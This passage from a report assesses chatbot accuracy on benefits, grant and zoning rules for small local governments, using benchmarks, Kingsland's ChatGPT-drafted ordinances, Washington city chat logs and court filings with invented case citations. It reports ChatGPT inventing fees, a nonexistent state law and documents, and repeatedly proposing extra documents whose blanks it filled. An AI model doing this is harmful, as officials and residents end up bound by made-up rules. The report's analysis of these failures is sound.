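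That explanation makes sense, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the earlier version, conversation and search each added about 7 points. The change comes mainly from the scores for single answers, which fell sharply even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 53.1 to 36.6 percent without search. Vals AI does not explain the change with either set of results.

The conversations also gave the models help that a real user might not. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the simulated client asked all the follow-up questions and the tested model asked none. The client's instructions included points that a good answer should cover, including the rule that the state actually applied. Such a client can draw out facts that a single answer would have omitted, so some of the gain probably came from the client's good questions. A town clerk who doesn't know what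 to ask would benefit less.

Search raised MiniMax-M3's score by 11 points when the model gave a single answer, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by almost 3. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question in the full condition and scored 56.6 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1 percent.

### Where local procedure defeated the models

The SNAP experts found that models consistently failed when the answer depended on the practice of a state, county or local office, such as how to replace a benefit card or reschedule a missed interview. Much of this information is missing from federal manuals and state websites, so a better search would not have found it.

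In the published sample conversation, the client asks how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Federal rules let a state remove the money 274 days after the last account activity or 274 days after each deposit. The model found both options but could not find out which one Missouri had chosen, partly because the state's policy memos were password-protected. The model reported this, advised the client to plan for the stricter option, and supplied a precise question for the state agency. According to the experts' notes, Missouri uses the stricter option.

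The model met three of the five criteria for that scenario. Still, its handling of the gap was close to ideal for a small office, because a client who followed the advice would not have lost any money. The same kind of answer would work well for a town asking about a state's invoice deadline.

Scores were also generally lower on recent changes in the law. Congress changed both the work requirements and immigrant eligibility in July 2025, but models did relatively well on exceptions to the work requirements and worse on immigrant eligibility. Vals AI suspects that people had written much more about the work requirements.

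County administration by itself made little difference. The median score was 57.9 percent for states where counties or regions run the program and 59.9 percent for the others. The county-run states include California, New York and Ohio, which have been written about extensively, so the comparison is weak evidence about small counties.

### Newer models and better answers

Models have improved a great deal on some questions of this type. In *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, Propel, a company that builds tools for people using benefits, reports asking 44 models one question in August and September 2025: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" Federal rules set a $3,000 savings limit for most households, but 37 states and the District of Columbia had dropped it for most applicants. Answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 suggested that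 the person was probably ineligible. Answers from the best newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, explained that eligibility depended on the state and named the 13 states that still had a limit. Some added that Nebraska's limit was $25,000, so the applicant could still qualify there.

This test used a single question, which Propel, a benefits company, had reason to think important. It still shows that a failure recorded with one model may be gone a year later. Propel sensibly recommends asking new models the same question as they come out.

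On the food-assistance leaderboard, newer models did not always score higher. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models from the June results, had 70.43. Claude Opus 5.5, though newer than Opus 5, scored 70.64, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63 against 66.51 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers train new models for many purposes at once, and a gain in programming or mathematics need not bring better advice on benefits, so an update to a town's chatbot may not improve the answers the town needs.

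Price did not reliably predict scores either. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.94 percent at about 8 cents per test, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $8.85 and scored slightly lower. The top-scoring model took about half an hour of working time per question, which may be acceptable for a grant application but is slow for a quick query.

### Finding the governing text

The most relevant tests for grant work are those in which the model has the official text. Unless the user uploads that text, the software has to find it first, which is surprisingly hard for legal questions.

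*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Housing Statute QA, a test built from a database of eviction laws. Legally trained researchers had compiled the database by looking up answers to the same questions in each jurisdiction. The test has 6,853 yes-or-no questions covering more than 50 jurisdictions, and software must find the relevant statutes among about 1.8 million passages of state law.

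Zheng and colleagues found that housing questions shared few words with the statutes that answered them, so methods that match keywords struggled. The overlap score was 0.09, compared with 0.27 for a common test built from everyday web searches. A clerk who asks whether the town can "just buy" a mower has the same problem, because the governing section refers to micro-purchases. The researchers got better results when a model first reasoned about what kind of rule might apply and the software then searched with that reasoning. A user can do something similar by asking the chatbot which rules could govern a purchase before asking for the answer.

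Most of the statutes in this test date from 2021, so anyone who runs it on a current model with live search could mark a correct answer wrong if a state has since changed its law.

### Reading the text once found

Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested both finding the relevant law and reading it. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws and publish the results in about 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the tables into questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from the federal act, and asked the yes-or-no ones to models from 2024, most of them small or inexpensive.

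Without retrieval, the models were right 54 percent of the time on average, barely better than chance. With retrieval, they were right 66 percent of the time. Retrieval also raised the share of existing state provisions they identified from 52 to 81 percent. But they still often said a state had a provision when it didn't, and only 57 percent of their "yes" answers were correct even with retrieval.

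Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand to separate search errors from reading errors. The search had placed the right section among its top five results 93 percent of the time, and the models picked out that section 73 percent of the time. When they did, they answered correctly 79 percent of the time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that these models misread the law in about one in five cases even after identifying the correct section. In one case, Gemini correctly reported that Colorado's definition of an employer depended on 20 days of employment, each in a different week. It then reported the federal threshold as 20 weeks, although the federal wording is almost the same.

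Supplying the text through retrieval helped more in states with smaller populations. The gain was large for Idaho and very small for California. This fits the idea that models retain less information about small places.

Researchers at Georgetown University gave GPT-4o the SNAP and Medicaid policies of seven states and had it summarize the rules and turn them into software (Beeck Center, *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*, 2025). The model did better when the logic was simple and the instructions were detailed. Rules with complex logic still needed outside knowledge and human review.

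### Research grants in South Korea

The published test closest to grant compliance comes from South Korea. Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, collected 12 documents, most of which govern how recipients may spend government research money. The documents range from a statute through decrees and spending standards down to a practical manual, an arrangement much like the American one. The test has 231 questions, which an AI model produced by rewriting 56 questions from a Korean funding agency's official guide and extending them to situations a grant administrator might face.

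A complete answer often needs several articles from different documents. Ju and Lee's own search method, the best they tried, placed all the necessary articles in its top ten results for only 46 percent of questions. It did so for 90 percent of questions that one article could settle, but for 11 percent of those where the answer depended on a condition and drew on several documents or rules at once.

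Ju and Lee also tested a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-35B, without the search step by giving it exactly the right articles. Still, only about half of its claims matched the reference answer. When they added related articles that did not govern the question, 18 percent of the model's citations were to those articles. This resembles a town uploading a long notice and relying on the model to decide which of several similar provisions applies.

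The first of those results probably makes the model look worse than it was. An AI judge compared each claim with the reference answer, so a true statement missing from the reference would have counted against the model. A stronger model might also do much better when given the right articles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model in the study, worked only from search results. About 53 percent of its citations were correct under an ordinary setup, rising to 66 percent when Ju and Lee made it list each rule first and attach its claims to that rule.

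A comparison test used HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure. Most search methods found nearly all the relevant provisions, and the best citation scores were around 85 out of 100, compared with about 55 for the Korean rules. The layering of rules therefore seems to account for much of the difficulty, though the language, questions and documents also differed.

### When the wording of the question matters

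Some misreadings concern the meaning of a single word, and a model's answer about that meaning can depend on how the user phrases the question. US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a term, and at least one has consulted chatbots about it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are suitable for this. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a policy that covers car accessories also covers a navigation device, and phrased each question in nine ways. Some versions only reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement.

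In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model found at least once across the nine versions that the policy covered the loss and at least once that it did not. The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 with the plainest wording did best, predicting the majority's view 83 percent of the time after the researchers adjusted the cutoff to fit the human answers. Always predicting that the policy covered the loss would have been right 61 percent of the time.

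These figures overstate the problem for a current chatbot. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and many had little or no training in following instructions. The researchers took the first word of each reply as the verdict, so the models could not reason before answering. Some of the nine versions contained double negatives, which people find confusing too. The headline figure also understates GPT-4's consistency. For about half the disputes, it gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine versions.

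Grant rules define many of their important terms, and a definition overrides the ordinary meaning. The test therefore applies mainly to words that a notice leaves undefined, such as "community" or "partner". For those words, a town can easily check whether the answer stays consistent by asking "Are we eligible?" and then "Are we excluded?" But it can also mislead itself by rephrasing the question until it gets the answer it wants, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping" and warn against.

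### From these tests to a town's grant

A town's question about the Uniform Guidance is in one way easier than most of the questions above, because the federal text is the same in every state and much discussed. Claude's score of 21 percent on Medicaid limits for parents is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on federal audit rules. It may be a better estimate of its accuracy on state thresholds that change every year, which are a similar kind of fact.

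Tests that give the model the documents are closer to the task of reading a funding notice, but they mostly used models that are now old or were never among the strongest. It is unknown how much better the leading models of late 2026 would do on the same material. One test, from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), does use the Code of Federal Regulations itself, which was chosen because its nested structure and frequent cross-references make it hard to search. The test's 20 questions are too few to give a dependable error rate for any part of the grant rules.

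The food-assistance test also doesn't weight errors by severity, so missing a warning about card theft counts the same as missing the rule that decides whether a family gets food assistance. Vals AI says it would like to classify its questions by what is at stake. A similar classification for grants would separate a forgotten formatting tip from a wrong answer about whether the town may spend the money.

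The tests also don't compare models, on the same questions, with the help a town would otherwise have, such as a part-time clerk, a state grants office or a regional planning agency. The published scores therefore don't show whether a model that meets 77 percent of the criteria is worse than an experienced caseworker, or better than a tired clerk reading a 90-page notice.

The difference between simple and layered questions is more likely than any single percentage to carry over to small local governments. If a town uploads a notice and asks for the application deadline, the answer is usually in one passage, and the clerk can check it in a minute. If the town asks whether it may charge a particular cost to the grant, the answer may depend on the notice, the Uniform Guidance, the state's agreement and the date of the award. The Korean results suggest that the software will often fail to gather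 all of these, and the Missouri example shows that one of them may not be public.

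## What chat logs, surveys and reporting show about use

Researchers wrote the questions in those tests, and the questions town employees ask may be easier, harder or different. The best evidence about real use comes from public records requests, since an official's work chats can be public records, but it covers very few places. The fullest set of chats comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people whose manager gave a reporter an export of his ChatGPT history.

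The officials in these records mostly ask chatbots to write documents such as letters, policies and ordinances. Legal reading is involved indirectly, because a new ordinance has to fit state law and the city's existing code. An official who adopts a chatbot's finished draft relies on the chatbot to have interpreted both correctly.

### Kingsland's 1,974 sessions

In the fall of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used in making laws. The resulting article in the AI newsletter Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reports that some governments refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent all 1,974 sessions in his account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026.

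Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a staff lawyer, grant writer or communications officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and spend more time in the field on construction projects. He used a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers. His logs are therefore a poor guide to what the best models of the time could do, though probably a better one to what a small office uses.

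Spell's use of ChatGPT grew from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several exchanges almost every weekday by spring 2025. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the investigation, describes early months spent mostly on routine jobs such as editing emails. By spring 2025 he was also asking for rules on zoning variances, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers, and the city had begun regularly adopting ordinances, resolutions and policies with substantial parts written by ChatGPT.

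Two of the policies concerned federal law. In April 2024, ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to write one on the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnancy. The other was a nondiscrimination policy under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary for compliance staff, reports that the Title VI policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

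Title VI bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, so this policy is the closest thing to a grant-compliance document in the Kingsland reporting. Neither summary mentions a mistake in it. Template Title VI policies are common, and a language model should be fairly good at reproducing one. The greater risk is probably an omission, because federal agencies add their own requirements for notices and complaint procedures, and a one-line prompt is unlikely to name the agency.

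### A fee that nobody chose

In a session of about three minutes in October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow, the reversal of flow in a pipe that can carry contaminated water into the public supply. ChatGPT wrote a first draft, then offered to turn it into a fully formatted ordinance with definitions and a transition plan. Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. In its next two replies, ChatGPT offered to write a companion resolution setting fees and inspection schedules, and then a guide for city staff and water customers. He said yes to both.

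The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The package included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. Downing (2026) adds in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the superintendent did not recognize another of the fees.

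Spell had left the amount and frequency of the fee open, and ChatGPT supplied plausible ones. This was not a misreading in the usual sense, because there was no existing rule to get wrong. Once the city approved them, the annual fee became the controlling text. A clerk who later looked up the charge would find "annual" in an official document and have no reason to doubt it.

ChatGPT made this easier by often proposing the next step. Guillaud reports that from April 2025, more than half of its replies to Spell ended with such a proposal. Spell did not always accept, but each time he did, a package that had begun with one short request could gain another document with its own blanks to fill. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another adopted resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from.

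Vague wording was also a problem. In March 2025, Spell asked for rules for a tiny-house neighborhood that would limit its effect on existing neighborhoods and keep it looking tidy. Hsieh showed the result to a planning official from another county, who found many of the provisions unclear. One required a distance of at least roughly 500 feet from neighboring homes but didn't specify whether to measure from the house or the property line. On a large lot, that choice could determine whether somebody may build.

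### The data center ordinance

By late 2025, Spell had heard talk of a possible data center in Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He found regulations that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On December 23, he pasted them into ChatGPT and asked for a new ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in less than a minute. Over further exchanges, it wrote and edited most of the document, including the preamble and the standards for water, noise and generator testing.

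The council passed the ordinance 3-0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one council member said they did not know who had put it together but called it "really good work".

The ordinance limited large data centers to light and heavy industrial zoning and required a special permit. They had to be at least 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases, and use closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Raw Story reports that the city manager could waive the cooling requirement.

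Kingsland reportedly has no heavy industrial district. Kingsland's *Establishment of Districts*, the part of its zoning ordinance that names the city's districts, lists a "Wholesale and Light Industrial District" and a "General Industrial District". DeKalb's draft allowed large data centers only in that county's Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial districts. The most likely explanation is that the DeKalb wording remained after the rewrite.

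DeKalb never enacted the draft that Kingsland had borrowed. Its commission had been discussing the regulations since July 2025 and unanimously rejected them on June 23, 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). The draft was still under discussion when Kingsland voted three months earlier. A city may copy a good idea from a draft that isn't law, but it can't assume that the draft has been through the legal checks an adopted ordinance normally gets.

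Eleven days after the Kingsland vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey applied for an industrial park that could include data centers. Under his plan, the city would rezone about 536 acres to Light Industrial and annex another 146 acres with the same zoning, according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*. Kingsland has a light industrial district, so the reference to a nonexistent heavy industrial district did not affect his application.

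The missing public hearing mattered more. Transformer reported that Georgia law requires a hearing before zoning decisions and that Kingsland had not held one. Spell learned of the problem in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a river conservation group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

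### The city's review

Opposition to the industrial park grew quickly. On May 1, the commander of the nearby Kings Bay submarine base asked the city to postpone action, citing water supplies, the electric grid and the local environment. Tovey withdrew the application on May 4, hours before the planning board was due to consider it (The Current, *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County*, 2026).

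By then, city staff had reviewed the ordinance. According to a public notice, "more work needs to be done" on how the rules fit Kingsland's zoning regulations and on whether further steps "could have or should have been taken" before adoption. Spell apologized in the notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days, stop processing data center applications in the meantime, and invite public comment.

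The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Spell recommended a moratorium for the council's May 11 meeting. It also mentions criticism that the March adoption might have violated state public meeting laws. A speaker quoted by Landers (2026) in *The Tide* said in June that the application had led to a city moratorium. Downing reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

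The review happened because residents, a conservation group and the Navy cared about data centers. The backflow fees drew no such attention, and their problems emerged only when a reporter showed them to the water superintendent.

### Which errors were ChatGPT's

The heavy industrial district ordinance is the clearest example of a model's error. Spell asked ChatGPT for a Kingsland ordinance and got one that referred to another county's zoning map. Models in Feng's Medicaid test also gave answers for the wrong jurisdiction, but they were answering from memory. ChatGPT's mistake probably came from the DeKalb wording in the prompt, although giving a model a document usually improves accuracy.

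Spell is still partly responsible. A model cannot fit an ordinance to a zoning code it has not been given, and he could have pasted in Kingsland's list of districts along with the DeKalb text. A more careful response from the model would have included a request for that list or a note that the district names needed confirmation. Either would have prevented the error, as would a few minutes comparing the draft with the code.

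ChatGPT made up the backflow fees, but the city approved them. The superintendent spotted the problem when Hsieh asked, which suggests that someone at the city already knew enough to correct the draft. The waiver for cooling systems is a policy choice rather than a legal mistake. It gives power to the official who was preparing the draft, and council members could reasonably have wanted to know whether anyone had chosen it deliberately.

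The missing hearing appears to be the city's own failure. It is unclear whether Spell ever asked ChatGPT how Georgia requires a city to adopt zoning rules. A wrong answer to that question would be the kind of misreading this report covers. If he never asked, the strongest criticism of the model is that it produced a polished ordinance without making sure he knew about the hearing, which a lawyer drafting the same text would normally mention.

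The request to reword the email came entirely from Spell, and it became the story's headline. It provides very little evidence about whether chatbots read rules correctly, because someone else had already found the problem by then.

Cities copied each other's ordinances long before chatbots, and a hurried manager with a word processor could easily have left "heavy industrial" in the text too. ChatGPT made the drafting faster and perhaps made the result look more finished. This draft got a compliment, but a clumsy cut-and-paste job might have prompted a question at the council meeting.

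### "Every ordinance is reviewed"

Spell responded to the criticism by saying that people review every ordinance and that AI is not running the city. He said that if ChatGPT produces a document that meets the city's needs without changes, the city uses it.

The AI Governance Institute goes a little too far in treating the three-minute sessions and unchanged text as evidence that oversight failed. The length of a chat shows how long the drafting took, and staff could have read both drafts closely afterward. Two weeks passed between the backflow session and the city's approval, and nearly three months passed before the data center vote. Staff may also have left the text unchanged because it was good.

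The errors are better evidence than the timing, because a nonexistent zoning district and a mistaken fee got through whatever review took place. The review may have consisted of reading the draft for sense, which would not reveal either error because both provisions made sense. Finding the errors required comparing the draft with the zoning code and asking the person who runs the water system.

The AI Governance Institute reports that nobody told council members about ChatGPT's role before the votes and that Kingsland has no documented policy on using AI. A council member who assumed that a lawyer or planner had written the ordinance had less reason to ask where the district names came from, although disclosure would not in itself have corrected the ordinance.

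### Logs from two Washington cities

*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports on an earlier investigation that covered more people and a wider range of work. Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Sanford focuses on Bellingham and Everett because they responded fastest and most fully. Each has roughly 100,000 people, which is small by national standards but far larger than most places with a part-time clerk.

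Staff mostly used the chats for mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarizing meeting notes and softening the tone of emails. Some asked about legislative procedures and government funding the way other people use Google. Others had ChatGPT summarize court cases and legislation, write evaluation criteria for contracts, draft grant application materials and respond to audit recommendations.

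Sanford describes only one grant document in detail, a letter of support. The Lummi Nation had applied to the state's Department of Commerce for money to hire a coordinator for services to crime victims. The Bellingham mayor's assistant gave ChatGPT the department's request for proposals and asked for a letter that included facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's output fully or in part. The Lummi Nation did not get the grant, though nothing suggests the letter was the reason.

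Giving the model the request for proposals was sensible, because it could then address what the department had asked for. The stakes were also limited, since a letter of support imposes no conditions on the city. Asking for "some facts" without supplying any was riskier, because the model had to look up statistics or draw them from its training data for a letter the mayor would sign.

A response to an audit recommendation, in which a city says what it will do about a failure the auditor found, is more serious. A chatbot can help phrase the response, but it can also make it sound complete when the proposed fix doesn't meet the requirement the auditor cited. The city may then face the same finding the next year. Sanford reports that officials used ChatGPT for such responses but doesn't say whether any of them got a rule wrong.

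The logs do contain errors about rules:

- An Everett police officer asked for a social media policy for a civilian crime analyst, and the draft cited a state law that does not exist.
- An Everett finance official asked whether the city should keep a pollution cleanup liability on its books, and ChatGPT referred to a nonexistent document.

Both are hallucinations in the strict sense. The finance official noticed and told the chatbot that it "should not be quoting paragraphs that have totally different information in them". The complaint implies that the official checked the quotation against a source, which is the right response and requires knowing which source to open.

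ChatGPT also made mistakes in summarizing material that staff had supplied. Asked for the main themes in public comments on Everett's long-range plan, it put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported significant concern about rapid development. A staff member who read the comments found that they generally supported more housing. When the staff member challenged the summary, ChatGPT's reply included thanks and offered a revised analysis. Neither response would have been much use to someone who had not read the comments.

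Staff tried to prevent errors by giving ChatGPT instructions. One wrote in capital letters that it must use only the city's official website, and complained of having said so several times. Another, working on the racial-disparity analysis in the same Everett plan, said that accuracy was paramount and later added, "Do not hallucinate," but the chatbot kept making mistakes with the percentages. It is reasonable to ask a chatbot to use only official sources, but these exchanges show why the software has to enforce that restriction or a person has to check that it was followed.

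Everett's council approved updates to the plan that included large passages of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. Mayor Cassie Franklin was not worried because so many people go through the document. That is a fair defense for a city with a planning department, but in Kingsland the manager might draft an ordinance, do the legal review and present it to the council, so it could get much less checking.

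Everett told staff in July 2024 to label AI-generated material that it released for public policy decisions, and state guidance also favored labels, but none of the records that Sanford reviewed carried one. Some staff had paid subscriptions and others used the free version, until the city began moving everyone to Microsoft Copilot for security and compatibility.

The Washington logs predate GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The logs are therefore a better record of what officials ask for than of how often a current model would make mistakes.

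### How common the practice is

Transformer cites Gallup surveys in which more than 40 percent of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024. The figure includes both employees who use AI to polish emails and those who ask it what a grant allows. It also covers the whole public sector, so it doesn't show whether small town halls use AI more or less than state agencies do.

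Small governments might use AI more than large ones because they have more to gain from a tool that does several people's jobs, as Spell's history suggests. They might also use it less because they may have nobody to introduce it or pay for it. Mila Gascó-Hernández, a University at Albany professor who studies AI in local government, told Hsieh that smaller governments feel pressure to keep up with their peers and that many adopt AI before they have rules or training. She sees employees using its output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context". The Kingsland zoning error closely fits the last of these failures, not adapting the output to the local context.

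Reporting on AI use in very small places is only beginning. In *'It’s not foolproof'*, a story for the Missouri public radio station KBIA about the city government in Centralia, Berlin (2026) notes that data on how smaller cities use AI is scarcer than data on individuals' use. Centralia's uses included a digital flyer for a public meeting, with AI-altered images. Anyone in town can see a flyer and complain about it, but the public doesn't see a clerk's private question about a purchasing rule. This is one reason the visible uses of AI in small towns may be a poor sample of the consequential ones.

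### Tools built for grants

Some offices use software made for grant work instead of a general chatbot. Noveck's program developed one such tool, GrantWell, with the state of Massachusetts. It helps users find federal grants and can list the eligibility rules, required documents and deadlines in a particular funding notice. It also answers questions about the notice and helps draft the project narrative, the part of an application that explains what the applicant will do with the money.

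GrantWell therefore has much the same strengths and gaps as any model working from an uploaded notice. The town still has to look up the state's conditions and its own purchasing policy, and decide whether it can raise the local share of the cost. It also has to read the drafted narrative as a set of promises, because agencies often make the approved application part of the award. A sentence saying the town will hire two inspectors by June could become an obligation.

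No accuracy figures for GrantWell appear to be public, though they wouldn't be hard to produce for the simpler tasks. Grant staff could record the correct deadline, eligible applicants and matching requirement for a few dozen notices, then count how often the tool agrees. Until then, the claim that a specialized tool works better than a general chatbot given the same notice is plausible but untested.

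### People running for local office

A first-time candidate for a town council or school board has a similar problem reading the rules, usually with even less help. The rules fall into three groups, and different officials may administer each.

Filing rules for getting on the ballot set the filing dates, the office that accepts the papers, any fee, and how many voters must sign a petition. Eligibility rules cover matters such as age, voter registration, how long the candidate must have lived in the district, and whether the candidate may hold another public job. Campaign finance rules cover when to register a committee, who may give and how much, when to file reports, and what notice an advertisement must carry.

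State law sets most campaign finance rules for local races, and cities or counties may add their own, so a chatbot could easily give an answer for the wrong jurisdiction. The best-known contribution limit is the federal one, which was $3,500 per election from an individual for the 2025–2026 cycle. It applies to candidates for Congress and president, not to someone running for the county board, whose state may set a lower limit or none. But the federal ban on contributions from foreign nationals does cover local races, so it would be wrong to tell a local candidate that federal campaign finance law doesn't apply.

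The Hatch Act, a federal law on political activity by public employees, generally bars state and local employees from running in partisan elections if their salaries come entirely from federal loans or grants. Until early 2013, the ban was broader and could cover an employee whose main job was connected with a program that federal money only partly supported.

Suppose a county health worker asks whether she can run for the county board as a party's nominee. A federal grant pays half her salary and the county pays the other half. An outdated answer would be no. Under the current rule, the Hatch Act does not stop her, though state law or her employer's policy might. If a federal grant paid her whole salary, the answer would depend on whether the election was partisan. A good answer therefore requires knowing how her salary is funded and whether the election is partisan, and she may not know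 that either fact matters.

Mistakes about candidacy are also hard to repair. A candidate who files a day late may be off the ballot until the next election, perhaps four years away, whereas a town that misses one grant competition can often apply in a later one and carry on with its other work. If a person doesn't run because they were wrongly told they couldn't, the mistake leaves no trace.

Montana has an AI tool for questions about campaign practices. A tool limited to one state's rules should give fewer answers based on another jurisdiction's rules than a general chatbot would, if its documents are current. It can't cover everything a candidate needs, because the Commissioner of Political Practices oversees campaign finance, while local candidates generally file for the ballot with their county's election administrator. No accuracy figures for the tool appear to be public, so a candidate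 with a doubtful contribution would be wise to get a written answer from the commissioner's staff.

Most tests of chatbots on elections have used voters' questions, such as how to register or where to vote. No published test appears to cover the filing, eligibility and finance rules for local candidates across states. The Medicaid results suggest at most that chatbots may also get contribution limits wrong, since those vary by state too.

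There also appears to be no documented case of a candidate who lost a place on the ballot, paid a fine or decided not to run because a chatbot misread a rule. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because public records laws generally don't cover a private citizen's chats, and a candidate who files late has little reason to explain publicly where the wrong date came from. The Washington logs include one chat about a campaign, but it didn't concern election rules. A staff member gave ChatGPT the website of a boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that person.

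### What the logs leave out

Spell's willingness to release his whole account makes Kingsland unusual, and perhaps unrepresentative. An official who feared what the logs contained would have had more reason to refuse or delay. But Hsieh asked specifically for sessions used in making laws, so the search was more likely to turn up governments with something newsworthy in their logs. One manager's habits can show how an error gets into an ordinance, but not how many managers work this way.

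Even a cooperative city may not have complete records. The Washington requests produced no chats from elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work. She had not been logged in, so the service had not saved her chats. Lund considered the work "transitory" and outside the usual duty to keep records, and said she now logs in. Several of the released chats end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export its history, which suggests that the cities depended on individual staff to produce their own records.

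Errors that somebody caught are also easier to find in the logs. A reporter can spot an invented law when the next message is an angry complaint from the person who looked it up. If the employee had believed the answer, the chat would have ended there and looked like a success. To find that kind of error, a reporter would have to check the answer against the law that applied on that date, and repeat this for thousands of pages.

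Correct answers are just as hard to count. No one has graded every statement about a rule in the released chats, so the chats provide examples but not an accuracy rate. An office that used ChatGPT to find the right deadline 200 times would not have made the news.

Some misreadings may never be traced to a chatbot. If a town skipped its single audit in 2025 because a chatbot gave a clerk the wrong threshold, the state might discover the missing audit a year or more later. The state would then ask for the audit, and the town's file would probably contain no record of the question the clerk had typed into a free account.

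## Court filings by local governments that cited invented law

Court records hold the best-documented examples of local governments relying on invented law. A filing goes to a judge and usually to an opponent, and if it cites a case that does not exist, the judge may describe the error in a public order. By contrast, a clerk's private question to a chatbot may never come to light.

Most of the people who made these errors were lawyers, and most of the invented sources were court decisions. Grant questions more often depend on a regulation or an agreement, so these filings are better evidence of how a false answer goes unnoticed in an office than of how often a chatbot misreads a grant rule.

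### New Orleans

In June 2025, a man without a lawyer sued the city of New Orleans, its mayor, its police department and several officers, alleging they violated his civil rights. In January 2026, the city's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the suit. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that nine of the decisions cited in their brief did not exist as cited, and ordered the lawyers to explain (*Daniel Gentry v. Calvin Thompson et al*, 2026).

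The assistant city attorney who drafted the brief wanted decisions from federal courts in Louisiana. He started with Westlaw, a legal research service, and later turned to ChatGPT. He admitted he had not checked its citations or tried to read the nine cases. His supervisor, who had practiced law for roughly thirty years, substantially revised other parts of the brief. The invented cases appeared in bullet points, which is unusual in a brief, but the supervisor did not ask about them.

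Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Barbier found that the lawyers had violated this rule. He fined the drafter $250 and the supervisor, whom he considered more responsible, $1,000.

By then the law department had met with its litigation staff and begun writing a policy on generative AI, and the two lawyers had attended a seminar on using it. Both lawyers later resigned, according to ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*.

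New Orleans had safeguards that a small town lacks, including a paid research service and an experienced reviewer. The review failed because the supervisor edited the text around the citations without opening any of them. Kingsland's data center ordinance got through review with a similar error.

### An assessor without a lawyer

The case closest to a small office's situation comes from Indiana. Eric Grossman, the elected assessor of Tippecanoe County, is not a lawyer, but he filed an appeal in the Indiana Tax Court on behalf of his office. The court asked what entitled him to do so, and he answered with a brief. Judge Justin McAdam rejected his arguments in October 2025 in *Tippecanoe County Assessor v. Craig Goergen*.

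Grossman had cited a 2021 decision involving the assessor of another Indiana county, with a volume and page number. The decision does not exist. McAdam wrote that generative AI had probably invented it, though he could not be certain. He admonished Grossman but did not fine him.

The brief also relied on two real statutes, and the judge found that Grossman had misread both. Nobody has attributed the misreadings to AI, but they are the more useful part of the case for a town because a chatbot could make the same kind of mistake about a grant rule.

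The first statute provides that an assessor "may elect" to hire a lawyer for a tax court case. Grossman took this to mean he could also choose to have none. But the next subsection lets the assessor elect to use the attorney general's office, so the choice is between two sources of legal representation. The statute also applies only when the assessor is the defendant, but Grossman had brought the appeal himself.

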